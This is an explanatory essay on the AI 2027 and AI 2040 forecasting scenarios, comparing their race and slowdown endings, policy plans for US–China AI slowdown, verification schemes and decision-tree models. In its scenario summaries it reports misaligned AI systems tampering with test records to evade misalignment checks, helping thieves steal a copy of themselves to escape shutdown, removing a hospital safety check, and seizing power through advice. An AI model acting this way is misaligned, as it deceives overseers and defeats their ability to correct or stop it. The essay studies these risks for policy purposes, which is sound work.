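The three-month solution to alignment is the luckiest step in the story. Kokotajlo guesses that the real work would take more than a year, and he and his colleagues concede that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praises the scenario but treats the race ending as its only realistic path and complains of "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. That complaint seems too harsh as a criticism of the investigation, since questioning suspects separately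 is an old and sensible method, but it is fairer as a criticism of the alignment solution.

The slowdown also shrinks OpenBrain's lead. To protect what remains, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him emergency powers over industry, to close the AGI projects of five competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%. China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. The United States and China fail to agree on a treaty, but China doesn't attack. DeepCent suspects that its AI is misaligned and chooses a quick fix that doesn't work.

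In February 2028, OpenBrain is ahead again and the President chooses to race. The next system, Safer-3, has given him three strategies, including a deal with China, and he picks the one summed up as "We win, they lose". In April, some of the safety researchers ask for more time before OpenBrain goes further with Safer-4, which is superintelligent. They are worried because AI systems wrote most of the safety evidence. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The argument is much the same as in October 2027, but this time the people who want to continue win, and luckily Safer-4 is aligned.

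The slowdown therefore delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. Both endings then have an arms race, a rapidly growing robot economy and a secret bargain between American and Chinese AI. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 betrays China, while Safer-4 honestly reports the whole negotiation to the White House. As in the race ending, the two systems design Consensus-1 to enforce their agreement, but here one of them represents people. In 2030, a bloodless coup topples the Chinese government with help from the AI systems.

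Suppose, for illustration, that five things have to go right after the vote: the investigators catch Agent-4, it lets them shut it down, the new training works within months, China doesn't start a war, and nobody in charge immediately uses the AI to seize power. If each had a 70% chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 17%. A slowdown could also succeed by some other route, so its overall chance of ending well would be higher than that. Even so, the good ending depends on much more than the committee's vote.

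The vote matters because without it nobody would have investigated Agent-4 properly. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice at the branch point. They don't endorse much of what follows, and describe the ending as their best guess at how people might muddle through. They also say Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it. Their later *AI 2040* sets out the course they recommend.

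Both endings of *AI 2027* assume that Agent-4 is misaligned. The scenario has no branch in which Agent-4 is aligned and the committee gives up its lead unnecessarily by slowing down. The four members who vote to continue after the leak look foolish mainly because the reader knows that Agent-4 is misaligned and they don't.

### Who controls an aligned superintelligence?

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee's success in aligning the AI makes its own power a problem, because an aligned AI does what somebody intends. After the government merges the AI companies into OpenBrain, five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, sit on the committee. The full committee must approve changes to the AI's instructions. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, and they have a practical way to do it. A few executives and security staff could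 give the AI a hidden loyalty to themselves and wait while the government and the army came to depend on it.

Nobody uses the AI to seize power in 2027. Some of those who could are not that ruthless, and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. Safer-1's readable reasoning also makes a hidden loyalty easier to detect. The committee lets every member see the records of everyone's conversations with the AI. This stops one member from secretly using superintelligent advice against the others, but it doesn't protect the public if most of the committee plots together.

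The committee could use a superintelligent campaign adviser to decide the 2028 presidential election, but it gives both main parties the same access, partly out of principle and partly because a member might otherwise tell the press. The Vice President's opponent wants Congress to control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins the election.

People become much richer in the following years. The government provides a basic income, diseases disappear, and each person can carry a superintelligent adviser on their phone. However, even the richest rank below the few people who control the AI. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, which is competent and mostly pursues real criminals, but citizens would have little chance of resisting if it were used for something else.

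Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee gives up its power. If its members disagree, some could go to Congress, which might win control of the AI and eventually return that control to the public. If they agree, or remove those who object, they could probably keep power indefinitely. The struggle would most likely have happened in 2028, and outsiders might not know who had won. In a later summary, Rodriguez and Cox describe the ending as an irreversible concentration of power, which is one of the two outcomes the scenario allows. Readers can easily overlook this outcome because the story describes peaceful elections.

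### How the team wrote the endings

The team started from the present and wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next. The first period covered the months up to mid-2025. When the team reached an ending, it threw the draft away and started again. Besides its tabletop exercises, it drew on comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and on technical work.

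In an early workshop for the project, participants had two hours to write a scenario in five stages, ending with either the arrival of superintelligence or an explanation of why nobody would build it by 2074. Romeo Dean, who later helped write *AI 2027*, took part and has published the instructions. In them, the writer imagines a critic who complains that the story contains too many unjustified assumptions. The scenario is good enough if the critic can't think of any change, apart from removing detail, that would make it more plausible.

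This standard is reasonable because it compares one detailed story with equally detailed ones. But it fits the race ending, which the team wrote first, much better than the slowdown ending. The team chose the slowdown's outcome in advance and needed several versions to reach it, so the difference between the endings is a poor measure of how much slowing down would help on average.

The team was also much less sure about 2027 than about 2025 and 2026, for which it could mostly extend existing trends. It thought AI in 2027 might plausibly improve up to about five times faster or slower than in the story. At five times slower, Agent-4 would take years to appear, and the committee might have time to do more than choose between two bad options. Later criticism of the model behind these dates is separate from the question of whether the choice is realistic.

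### Two close rivals and an AI that fights back

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written in early 2026, changes two main assumptions of AI 2027. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only one month behind it, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. The dates stay the same so that readers can see the effects of the changes.

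Competition pushes the companies to release powerful systems sooner. One of NeuroMorph's systems removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. NeuroMorph responds by raising the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris keeps its system's reasoning readable for longer than its competitors do, and eventually builds an aligned system, Elara-3. By the time the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the public is angry and the government is paying attention.

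The President then makes the decision instead of a divided committee. He has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but the government concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The order comes too late because, earlier that month, Agent-4 had secretly helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy had allied with DeepCent's AI. The copy then spreads across the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept.

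*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* ends in a settlement after an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre and nuclear threats from Russia and China. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally get three quarters of the resources in space, and humans keep the rest under a world government led by the United States. To enforce the public part of the agreement, countries at first shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

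In a comment published with the story, Kokotajlo admits that the original slowdown ending has a flaw, since Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. In the variant, humans make the better choice and still lose most of their future because the AI acted first. A company that suspects its system therefore needs to restrict it before debating at length, particularly if the system also runs the company's computer security, as it does at OpenBrain.

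The variant is less informative about close competition. Its author gave little weight to the pressure that nearby rivals put on a leader, reasoning that OpenBrain spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment anyway. He also assumed that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government is more competent and that AI is more persuasive. So the happier parts of the story don't show that having more competitors is safer. More competitors might improve safety because one of several companies could succeed at alignment, but each company would also have less time to spare.

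The ending closely resembled the original slowdown, which surprised the author. He tried two endings without the secret bargain, and both ran into problems. He had borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and he let the agreement hold partly because a world war would have been harder to write. Kokotajlo finds the upheaval and the treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the team's exercises. The resemblance between the two endings is weak evidence that such a bargain is likely.

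### A later date and a different branch point

Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) moves the automation of coding from early 2027 to the turn of 2033. Dean wrote the story in three days and calls its endings weak. He also replaces the vote with the technological question of how long it takes to get from automated coding to superintelligence.

In the fast branch, the AI takeoff takes a few months. The American company in the lead finds its systems worryingly misaligned, so it pauses for a month or two to work out how to teach the next one to love humans. At first the new AI treats people as a child treats favourite toys, but its interests change, and about a century later it destroys humanity. The pause doesn't save anyone because the company has too little time and chooses a method that doesn't last.

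In the slow branch, which takes more than two years, China wins. By 2032 China has about 200 million robots, five times as many as the United States, and it can soon make AI chips for a fifth of what American companies pay. Chinese researchers have time to make alignment work. The two countries sabotage each other, and China's superintelligence arrives in June 2035, with the United States four months behind. The United States surrenders once China can shoot down American nuclear missiles. China keeps at least 90% of the galaxies for its own vision of the future and gives everyone else the rest.

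Dean doesn't think China is naturally more careful. He thinks a fast transition favours America, which starts with more computing power, but leaves little time to work out how to keep control of AI. A slow one gives both countries more time for safety, but also gives China time to catch up. If he is right, a country that slows everything down to solve alignment may also help its rival win, unless the rival slows down too.

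The later date matters in the slow branch because China has spent the extra years learning to make advanced chips. The 2026 variant assumes that many of its events would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, since the speed of the transition matters more than its date. Dean's fast branch fits that view fairly well, but his slow branch suggests that the date can change which country has a lead it can give up. No single meeting decides the outcome in either of his branches, which also makes the committee's vote seem a less natural point for the scenarios to diverge.

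### Would a two-month lead really decide everything?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that *AI 2027* underrates defence and so overrates the advantage of moving first. If he is right, America could let DeepCent catch up, or even get slightly ahead, without handing China control of the future. That would greatly weaken the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4.

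The slowdown ending partly supports him. When the two countries' AI systems are about equally good in December 2027, neither side's hackers can achieve much. But by February, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 200 and DeepCent's by 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. OpenBrain also has far more computing power to run its hackers. Even so, a 40% slowdown is a large effect for a modest advantage in AI, and anyone who expects better defences has reason to question it.

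Defence would help less in the race ending, where Agent-5 gains power mainly by giving good advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. When the attack comes, the American and Chinese systems have already joined forces, so humans have no trustworthy AI to defend them, and a two-month lead over DeepCent makes little difference.

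The 2026 variant adds that a misaligned AI can choose the easiest field to attack in, whether hacking, biology or manipulating people, while defenders need to be good enough in all of them. But humans in that story also have Elara-3 on their side, and Agent-4 and its ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over and decide to negotiate.

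## What courses does AI 2040 set before governments?

In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten decides whether one company should slow down. *AI 2040* gives the main decision to the American president. In this scenario, the AI of 2027 and 2028 is more capable than today's but not very different, and companies still employ plenty of programmers. But AI disrupts enough jobs to become the main issue of the 2028 election. The president who takes office in 2029 has about a year before companies can fully automate AI research, and can choose from five courses, called Plans A, B, C, D and S.

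The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the company that wins the race to AGI to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone. A US president, however, can restrain all the American companies at once, so that none loses ground to another, and can also offer China a deal.

This assumes that politicians will come to share AI 2040's view of AI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thinks this unlikely, because most politicians treat AI and China as separate problems. The commenter also points out an obvious omission, that the government might take over the AI companies. A nationalised project could still race, slow down or stop, so the five plans would remain open, but a president could misuse a government-owned project much more easily.

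### Where the five plans come from

The letters come from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which sorted strategies by how much political will they require and how much lead time they provide for safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, later co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. *AI 2040* kept most of the letters but changed their meanings.

| Plan | Greenblatt's scheme | *AI 2040* |
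|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation, with about ten years for safety work | Verified US–China slowdown, with superintelligence in 2040 |
| B | One to three years of lead time, secured by the US government | A short slowdown, plus sabotage of Chinese AI to gain time |
| C | A leading company that spends its lead of two to nine months | A slowdown of a few months at most, so that America stays ahead |
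| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A race at full speed |
| E | Almost no safety effort | No separate plan |
| S | No separate plan | A halt to the development of new frontier AI |

Greenblatt's plans describe situations safety researchers might face and what they could do in them. Nobody would choose his Plan D, in which a few worried employees get some computing power and do what they can. In *AI 2040*, however, a president can choose Plan D or end up with it by doing nothing.

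Greenblatt advised people to concentrate on Plans C and D, while *AI 2040* devotes the most space to Plan A. These priorities can be consistent, since an employee of an AI company can improve its safety work but can't sign a treaty with China. Greenblatt's scheme also deals only with misalignment, while Plan A has to prevent power concentration and war between great powers as well. This is one reason Plan A contains much more than a slowdown.

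### Racing, slowing a little and sabotage

In Plan D, the companies race through the intelligence explosion while the government helps them put AI in charge of weapons design, robot factories and parts of the armed forces. China does the same, and each country cites the other as its reason. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that building an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed is probably impossible, and compared it to building a safe car while spending nothing on safety. Plan D could also fail before anyone builds a superintelligence. Kokotajlo imagines Vladimir Putin watching American companies take Russia's jobs and wondering whether their AI will find a counter to his nuclear weapons next month.

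Under Plan C, the government makes the companies spend a few months of their lead over China on safety work, but never so much that China could overtake them. The size of the lead therefore determines how much safety work gets done, however dangerous the AI turns out to be. If Kokotajlo is right about how long the work takes, Plan C doesn't allow enough time to finish it.

The companies also have to decide when to use those months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of one of the scenario's supplements, favours continuing until AI is good enough to take over the work from humans, then pausing. This accepts some risk of losing control before the pause in exchange for more time to make the handover safe. The advice could change if methods of controlling AI stop working before that point, or if the lead is large.

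In Plan B, the United States slows down as in Plan C but also sabotages Chinese AI projects so that China takes longer to catch up. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks cut the speed of Chinese research by 40%. If the United States stopped with a three-month lead, attacks that effective would give it five months before China caught up. To get a year, the minimum in Greenblatt's version of Plan B, it would have to cut China's speed by 75%. In *AI 2040*, the sabotage leads to open conflict.

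Sabotage has a different purpose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They want states to deter one another with the threat of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, by hacking or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. But Plan B needs the United States to be much better at sabotage than China. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, China could sabotage American projects in return, and the United States might lose as much time as it gained.

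The two countries also negotiate in Plans B, C and D, but the talks fail each time because the United States won't let China check American compliance and China won't accept a deal on trust. AI 2040 assumes this refusal, but a president who preferred Plan C could in principle admit Chinese inspectors, and the result would look much more like Plan A. So the branches differ both in how much America wants to slow down and in whether it will open its data centres.

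### Why China might agree, and how each side could check

*AI 2040* assumes that America acts wisely but requires everyone else to act believably, as Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text without being listed as an author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He gives two reasons for China to accept an enforced tie. Its leaders share the worries about social disruption and losing control of AI, and they are behind, so a tie would improve their position.

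Alexander's argument that China would accept the deal is good, but it makes the American decision harder to believe. The deal attracts China because the United States, which is ahead, would give up its lead, and that would put off many American presidents. American agreement, which AI 2040 takes for granted, may therefore be the least plausible step in the deal.

Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two had been close to enemies, and Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets throughout, yet their staffs coordinated constantly. He expects hundreds of officials in each government to work together, rather than just sign a treaty. The comparison is too favorable to Plan A, because the wartime allies were already fighting Germany, whereas in 2029 the greatest dangers from AI would still be mostly a forecast.

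In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If the two governments used these talks to prepare verification, as IFP recommends, Plan A would be easier to start, but talks can continue for years without either government allowing inspectors into its data centres.

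According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, the deal begins crudely, with a halt to large-scale AI research and training for about six months in 2029. Each country declares where its AI chips are, and inspectors visit to check. They don't need access to the research itself, because the deal bans any that takes much computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure that none left the building. Countries could start immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

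A declaration is of little use if it leaves out a secret data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and because they use as much electricity as a small city. The two governments would trace other chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, which makes them. The AI Futures Project thinks this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips also went to licensed data centres.

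Once AI training resumes, each side has to know what the chips are being used for as well as how many there are. This requires monitoring devices that nobody has finished developing. Astral Codex Ten estimates that developing them would take one to two years, which is longer than the six-month halt, so engineers would have to start well before the two presidents agreed. The devices would be relatively cheap. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo put the cost at a few billion dollars for the first devices and perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

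*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, gives the technical claims some outside support. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it finds that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Verification therefore depends more on political will and early investment than on undiscovered technology. The report says much less about whether a government would act on a violation it found.

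### How Plan A uses the extra time

Plan A has four principles: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely and make progress reversible. To buy time, the two countries ban an intelligence explosion but allow ordinary progress. Existing companies train new models in monitored data centres, under a capability limit that the countries raise together.

In the mid-2030s, governments pause AI development at systems that match top human experts at almost everything. Because AI 2040 doesn't assume that these systems are aligned, it relies on keeping them inside guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report suspicious behaviour to people. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment. If they fail to solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely.

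In AI 2040, humans hand over final authority for the most dangerous decisions around 2040 to AI systems that they have come to trust. Presidents still govern from day to day, but an AI could refuse to launch nuclear weapons for somebody attempting a coup. The AI therefore has to judge when to refuse an order. One author, replying to a reader on behalf of the AI Futures Project, agreed that making AI philosophically competent enough might be very difficult and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

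Spreading AI widely means letting dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leader. Kokotajlo would like AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last, so that the public sees what AI can do before the companies use it to develop AI faster. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can check what it does; there is no world regulator. Smaller countries get access to the AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, though they have little say in setting them.

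### Can research be public and secure?

Total research transparency is the most unusual of the four principles. Companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train their most capable AI, including code, experiments and the methods used to give it values. Customers' conversations would mostly stay private, because companies would serve customers from separate data centres. Members of the public could buy computing power in the research centres and run their own experiments on the newest models.

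*AI 2040* supports research transparency mainly because it predicts that governments and companies will make bad decisions during Plan A, which it considers the plan's most worrying way to fail. A regulator deciding which training methods are too dangerous to allow would currently have to ask the companies' own staff, who have an interest in the answer. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes publication as the main way the regulation gets decided.

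Publication should also weaken the incentive to race. Many researchers would like AI to keep reasoning in readable text, but each company has a reason to try neuralese in case a competitor does. If every company had to publish its methods at once, a company that switched to neuralese would lose the safety benefit of readable reasoning and gain almost no advantage. It could still profit from using a new method a few weeks before anyone else, especially if the others were slow to copy it, but that is much less tempting than a secret it could keep for years.

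Openness conflicts with security, and AI 2040 tries to manage this by making the methods public while keeping the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, inside the guarded data centres. To make theft harder, it limits the research centres to sending out about one megabyte of information per second, all of it copied to a public database.

That limit still allows about 32 terabytes a year. A thief who used the whole channel could remove a three-terabyte model in about a month, unless somebody noticed. Astral Codex Ten says stealing a model over the network would take decades, but that is true only of models many times larger. The public record of outgoing data may be a better safeguard than the speed limit.

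Total transparency would leak AI methods almost by definition, and the supplement estimates that about 67% of the progress in them would reach secret projects. If researchers worked behind a security barrier and published only redacted reports, the figure would still be about 47%, because they could go home and tell their governments what they had learned. Locking researchers and auditors inside might reduce it to 14%, but the outside world would then have to trust the auditors' decisions. The authors call these very rough guesses and admit they aren't security experts.

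*AI 2040* favors openness because it treats bad regulation as a bigger worry than secret projects. That choice is reasonable if the hidden 1.5% of chips is as harmless as the paper suggests. It calculates that a country using those chips would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that such projections assume the basic way of building AI will stay the same. If somebody publishes a method that needs far fewer chips, a small hidden project could suddenly become dangerous. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that such discoveries have been rare. But that record comes from human researchers, and by the mid-2030s Plan A would have billions of expert-level AI systems that might discover such a method.

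Transparency has drawbacks even if nobody runs a secret project. Companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, because they would have to publish the results. AI 2040 concedes that the leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the idea. Nobody can take back a published method, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that progress should be reversible.

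### Data centres that a rival can destroy

Reversibility addresses a problem that the slowdown creates. Countries keep building data centres while the deal lasts. If it then collapses and everyone races again, they will have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as they would have had in 2030, and the intelligence explosion will be even faster. AI 2040 therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which any collapse of the deal would destroy the computing power added since it was made.

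The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within easy reach of China. China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep working. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop sending the messages and, if necessary, bomb the buildings. Kokotajlo hopes it could do so without killing anyone or starting a world war. Each country would keep its old chips in storage, so if the deal collapsed, both would have roughly the computing power they had before it.

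Plan A resembles MAIM, but it makes the threat part of an agreement. Under MAIM, a government has to learn from its spies that a rival is bidding for dominance, decide for itself what counts as such a bid, and perhaps attack the rival's territory. Plan A provides inspectors, a list of what the rival may do, and a target in a third country. This should reduce the risk of a mistake that leads to war, but it requires both countries to make themselves vulnerable before either has done anything wrong.

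Tom Davidson makes the most detailed criticism of this arrangement in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the new data centres to a huge pile of dry wood that a city builds to study an approaching fire. Computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

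At that speed, even a short delay could make the plan fail. China might need several days to find out that the United States was cheating and several more to destroy American data centres. By then, the Americans could have copied the new AI to somewhere safe. They might also have used millions of AI experts to find weaknesses in the monitoring or disable the shutdown mechanism. The plan also becomes harder when other countries catch up. If some European data centres were within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe on its own.

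Davidson worries most about whether China would carry out the threat. Just as the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back, China might leave American data centres alone because the United States would destroy Chinese ones in return. China would suffer an immediate and enormous economic loss, and the cheater might still be ahead. Destroying the data centres also wouldn't be enough, since chip factories and robots could soon replace them. By the 2030s, those factories and robots would make up most of the economy.

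Withholding the coded messages would be a much easier decision than bombing, because a government that suspected a violation could stop the chips for a day and apologise if it was wrong. That would help when the government was honestly unsure, but not against a cheater that had prepared for a shutdown. Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable but also give AI a dangerous power years before the planned handover.

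His alternative is to stop building chips and improve AI slowly through better methods. This would leave less computing power to fuel a sudden explosion in AI capabilities. If the approach proved too risky, countries could add chips later, which would be much easier than removing chips that an economy already depends on. But bigger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than smaller, cleverer ones that use neuralese, and secret projects can obtain better methods more easily than data centres. Forethought's article leaves the question open but leans towards starting with better methods, mainly because that is easier to reverse.

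Davidson also thinks Plan A strengthens China too much. In the scenario, America has ten times as much computing power as China before the deal, but less than twice as much in 2040. Destroying the new data centres would restore the old ratio, but China would keep everything it had learned from published research. He fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a single global dictator. But he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI more than it increases this danger, and he is sympathetic to the plan overall.

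### Would it be safer to stop?

The S in Plan S stands for "shut it all down". A president might choose it because much of the public already dislikes AI, but America would still need an agreement with China. In the scenario, companies can run existing AI and build data centres for it, but they can't create new models. Kokotajlo thinks existing AI alone would change the world over the following 20 years about as much as the internet did.

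A halt is easier to check than Plan A because inspectors can treat any large training run as a violation. It also produces no new methods that could leak or that regulators would have to assess for safety. The six-month halt in 2029 is essentially a short Plan S, and MIRI has proposed a similar but much longer halt. Readers may wonder why the two countries start training again.

Alexander answers that the agreement won't last forever. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If countries spend 50 years doing nothing and the agreement then fails, they are back where they started. Meanwhile, chips and methods improve, so a secret project may eventually need so few chips that nobody can find it. Waiting also leaves more time for other dangers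 that AI might help address, such as engineered pandemics.

Most of these arguments also apply to Plan A, because it has to last for at least ten years too. The risk of a secret project is a better reason to prefer Plan A. If everyone else's AI stops improving, a secret project can overtake it even with slow progress, whereas under Plan A the project has to catch up with AI that keeps improving. But Plan A depends on getting honest help from AI that may not be aligned. If that doesn't work, AI 2040 proposes extending the pause, which would leave the world in something like Plan S with far more capable AI and far more chips.

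A stricter halt could also cover chips, by closing the most advanced factories and destroying some existing chips. This would remove Davidson's dry wood and slow any later race. But it would be very expensive, and any chips a government managed to hide would become more valuable.

### An economy that doubles every year

AI 2040 projects that the world economy will grow by about 85% a year in 2032–33 under Plan A, even though the plan is a slowdown. The American economy normally grows by 2% or 3% a year. Growth becomes so fast that countries agree to cap it at one doubling a year through tradable permits for computing power. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. The government pays each citizen a dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices.

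Many readers find these figures unbelievable, and Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, disputes the economics. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answers that the real disagreement is about how capable AI will become. If AI and robots can do every job in making chips and more robots, factories can multiply without waiting for human workers, and very fast growth follows. The group guesses that Krier doesn't expect AI to get that far, though it says it doesn't understand his views well.

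Full automation is necessary for such fast growth, but it may not be enough. Mines, power stations and building permits could all slow growth even if no human had to work in the factories. The case for a slowdown doesn't depend on the exact growth rate, since a misaligned AI could be dangerous even in an economy growing by 5%. Slower growth would make Plan A safer in one respect, because fewer chips would pile up. But it would also leave less money for the dividend, and governments might find it harder to keep voters patient while AI took their jobs.

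### Starting with rules at home

In *AI 2040*, the president seeks a deal with China before slowing American companies down. By August 2026, Kokotajlo was instead recommending that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expected regulating American companies to slow Chinese developers as well, because they learn so much from American ones.

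The change makes the plan easier to begin because Congress could limit the share of computing power that companies use for research without waiting for a treaty or new monitoring hardware. Kokotajlo also wants the government to track chips, protect whistleblowers and hire more people who understand AI. Each of these would be useful even without an agreement with China.

At first, this would look much like Plan C. Under Plan C, however, the United States uses the months it gains to try to stay ahead, and keeps its data centres closed. Under Kokotajlo's new approach, it would use them to build the monitoring system, and would have to let Chinese inspectors check that its companies were obeying the rules. If China still refused, the president would have to decide whether to drop the rules while America was still ahead.

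## How can the choices be modelled as a decision tree or a game?

A decision tree is a branching scenario with probabilities and values added. At a decision node, an actor chooses between branches. At a chance node, something happens that no actor in the tree controls, and each branch has a probability. Every path ends at a leaf, which has a number for how much the decision-maker values that outcome. In *AI 2027*, the committee's vote would be a decision node, the success or failure of the new training method would be a chance node, and each ending would be a leaf.

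Analysts solve a tree by backward induction, starting at the leaves and working back to the first decision. At each chance node, they multiply the value of every branch by its probability and add the results to get the expected value. At each decision node, they assume the actor picks the branch with the highest value. They work backwards because the best choice now depends on what people will do later. For example, if a company is bound to give in to its investors after a month, a planned six-month pause is worth no more than a one-month pause.

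### One choice with invented numbers

Suppose the company with the odd test result can either race or slow down. The numbers here are invented. If it races, it stays ahead but has a 40% chance of losing control of its AI. If it slows down, it has a 70% chance of keeping its lead, and its risk of losing control is then only 25%. But there is a 30% chance that a rival takes the lead, and the rival, which is less careful, has a 50% chance of losing control.

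Slowing down therefore ends in a loss of control 32.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5). This is below 40%, so someone who cares only about avoiding an AI takeover should want the company to slow down, even though this sometimes puts a worse company in the lead.

The company's leaders may also care who succeeds. Let their own success be worth 1, a loss of control 0, and the rival's success v. Racing is worth 0.6. Slowing down is worth 0.7 × 0.75 for the cases where they keep the lead, plus 0.3 × 0.5 × v for the cases where the rival overtakes them and succeeds. The total is 0.525 + 0.15v, which exceeds 0.6 only if v exceeds 0.5. So the leaders should slow down only if they think the rival's success would be more than half as good as their own.

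Two people could agree on every probability in this tree and still disagree about what to do. A safety researcher who thinks it hardly matters which company succeeds might set v at 0.9. An official who fears a Chinese victory might set it at 0, or below 0 if they think a Chinese superintelligence would be worse than a misaligned one. Two members of the *AI 2027* committee might switch sides if their view of China changed slightly.

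The value a leader places on the rival's success, v, matters less when the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. With the other numbers unchanged, a leader who places no value on the rival's success should still slow down if the chance of being overtaken is below 20%. This is one reason a longer lead makes safety work easier.

The result also depends on which decisions the tree includes. Suppose the company would notice if a rival were about to overtake it and could then start racing again, with a 45% chance of losing control because of the rush. Backward induction starts with this later choice. Racing again is worth 0.55 and letting the rival pass is worth 0.5v, so the company races for any v up to 1. Slowing down at the start is then worth 0.525 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.69, which beats 0.6 whatever the company thinks of its rival. The president in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does something similar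 when he races again in February 2028. But the company can only do this if it has current information about its rival.

### Building a tree from what people want and fear

Experts can often say what a president fears more easily than they can estimate its probability. Scenario bundle analysis, which the game theorist Reinhard Selten developed with the political scientist Amos Perlmutter, turns such judgments into trees. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) gives the method a more complete mathematical form that programmers can build into software.

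The analysts start with a database of the actors and the coalitions they might form, including their characteristics, relationships and available actions. It also lists outside events that could affect them and records each actor's attitudes. Selten's early applications used only aims and fears, and Pitz and Ferraz add beliefs, desires, intentions and the joint commitments of coalitions. Experts can rate the strength of an attitude from 0 to 5. For the company in the example, they might record that the chief executive believes the rival is three months behind, strongly wants to release first, and fears a leak to the press slightly more than a misaligned system.

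The analysts then build trees whose branches are consistent with the database. Each position in a tree belongs to an actor, a coalition or an event. Each actor ranks the endings, so the analysts don't have to estimate how much better one ending is than another. The same database usually allows several trees, because experts may disagree about what an actor believes or can do. The analysts select some of these trees to form the "bundle".

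Pitz and Ferraz look for two paths through each tree. They find the most rational path by backward induction, with every actor choosing what it prefers, and the most likely path by multiplying the estimated probabilities along the branches. If the two paths differ, the actors may be misjudging each other, unable to make believable promises, or under pressure to escalate. The paths could well differ in an AI race, for example if both sides would prefer a pause but experts expect them to race anyway.

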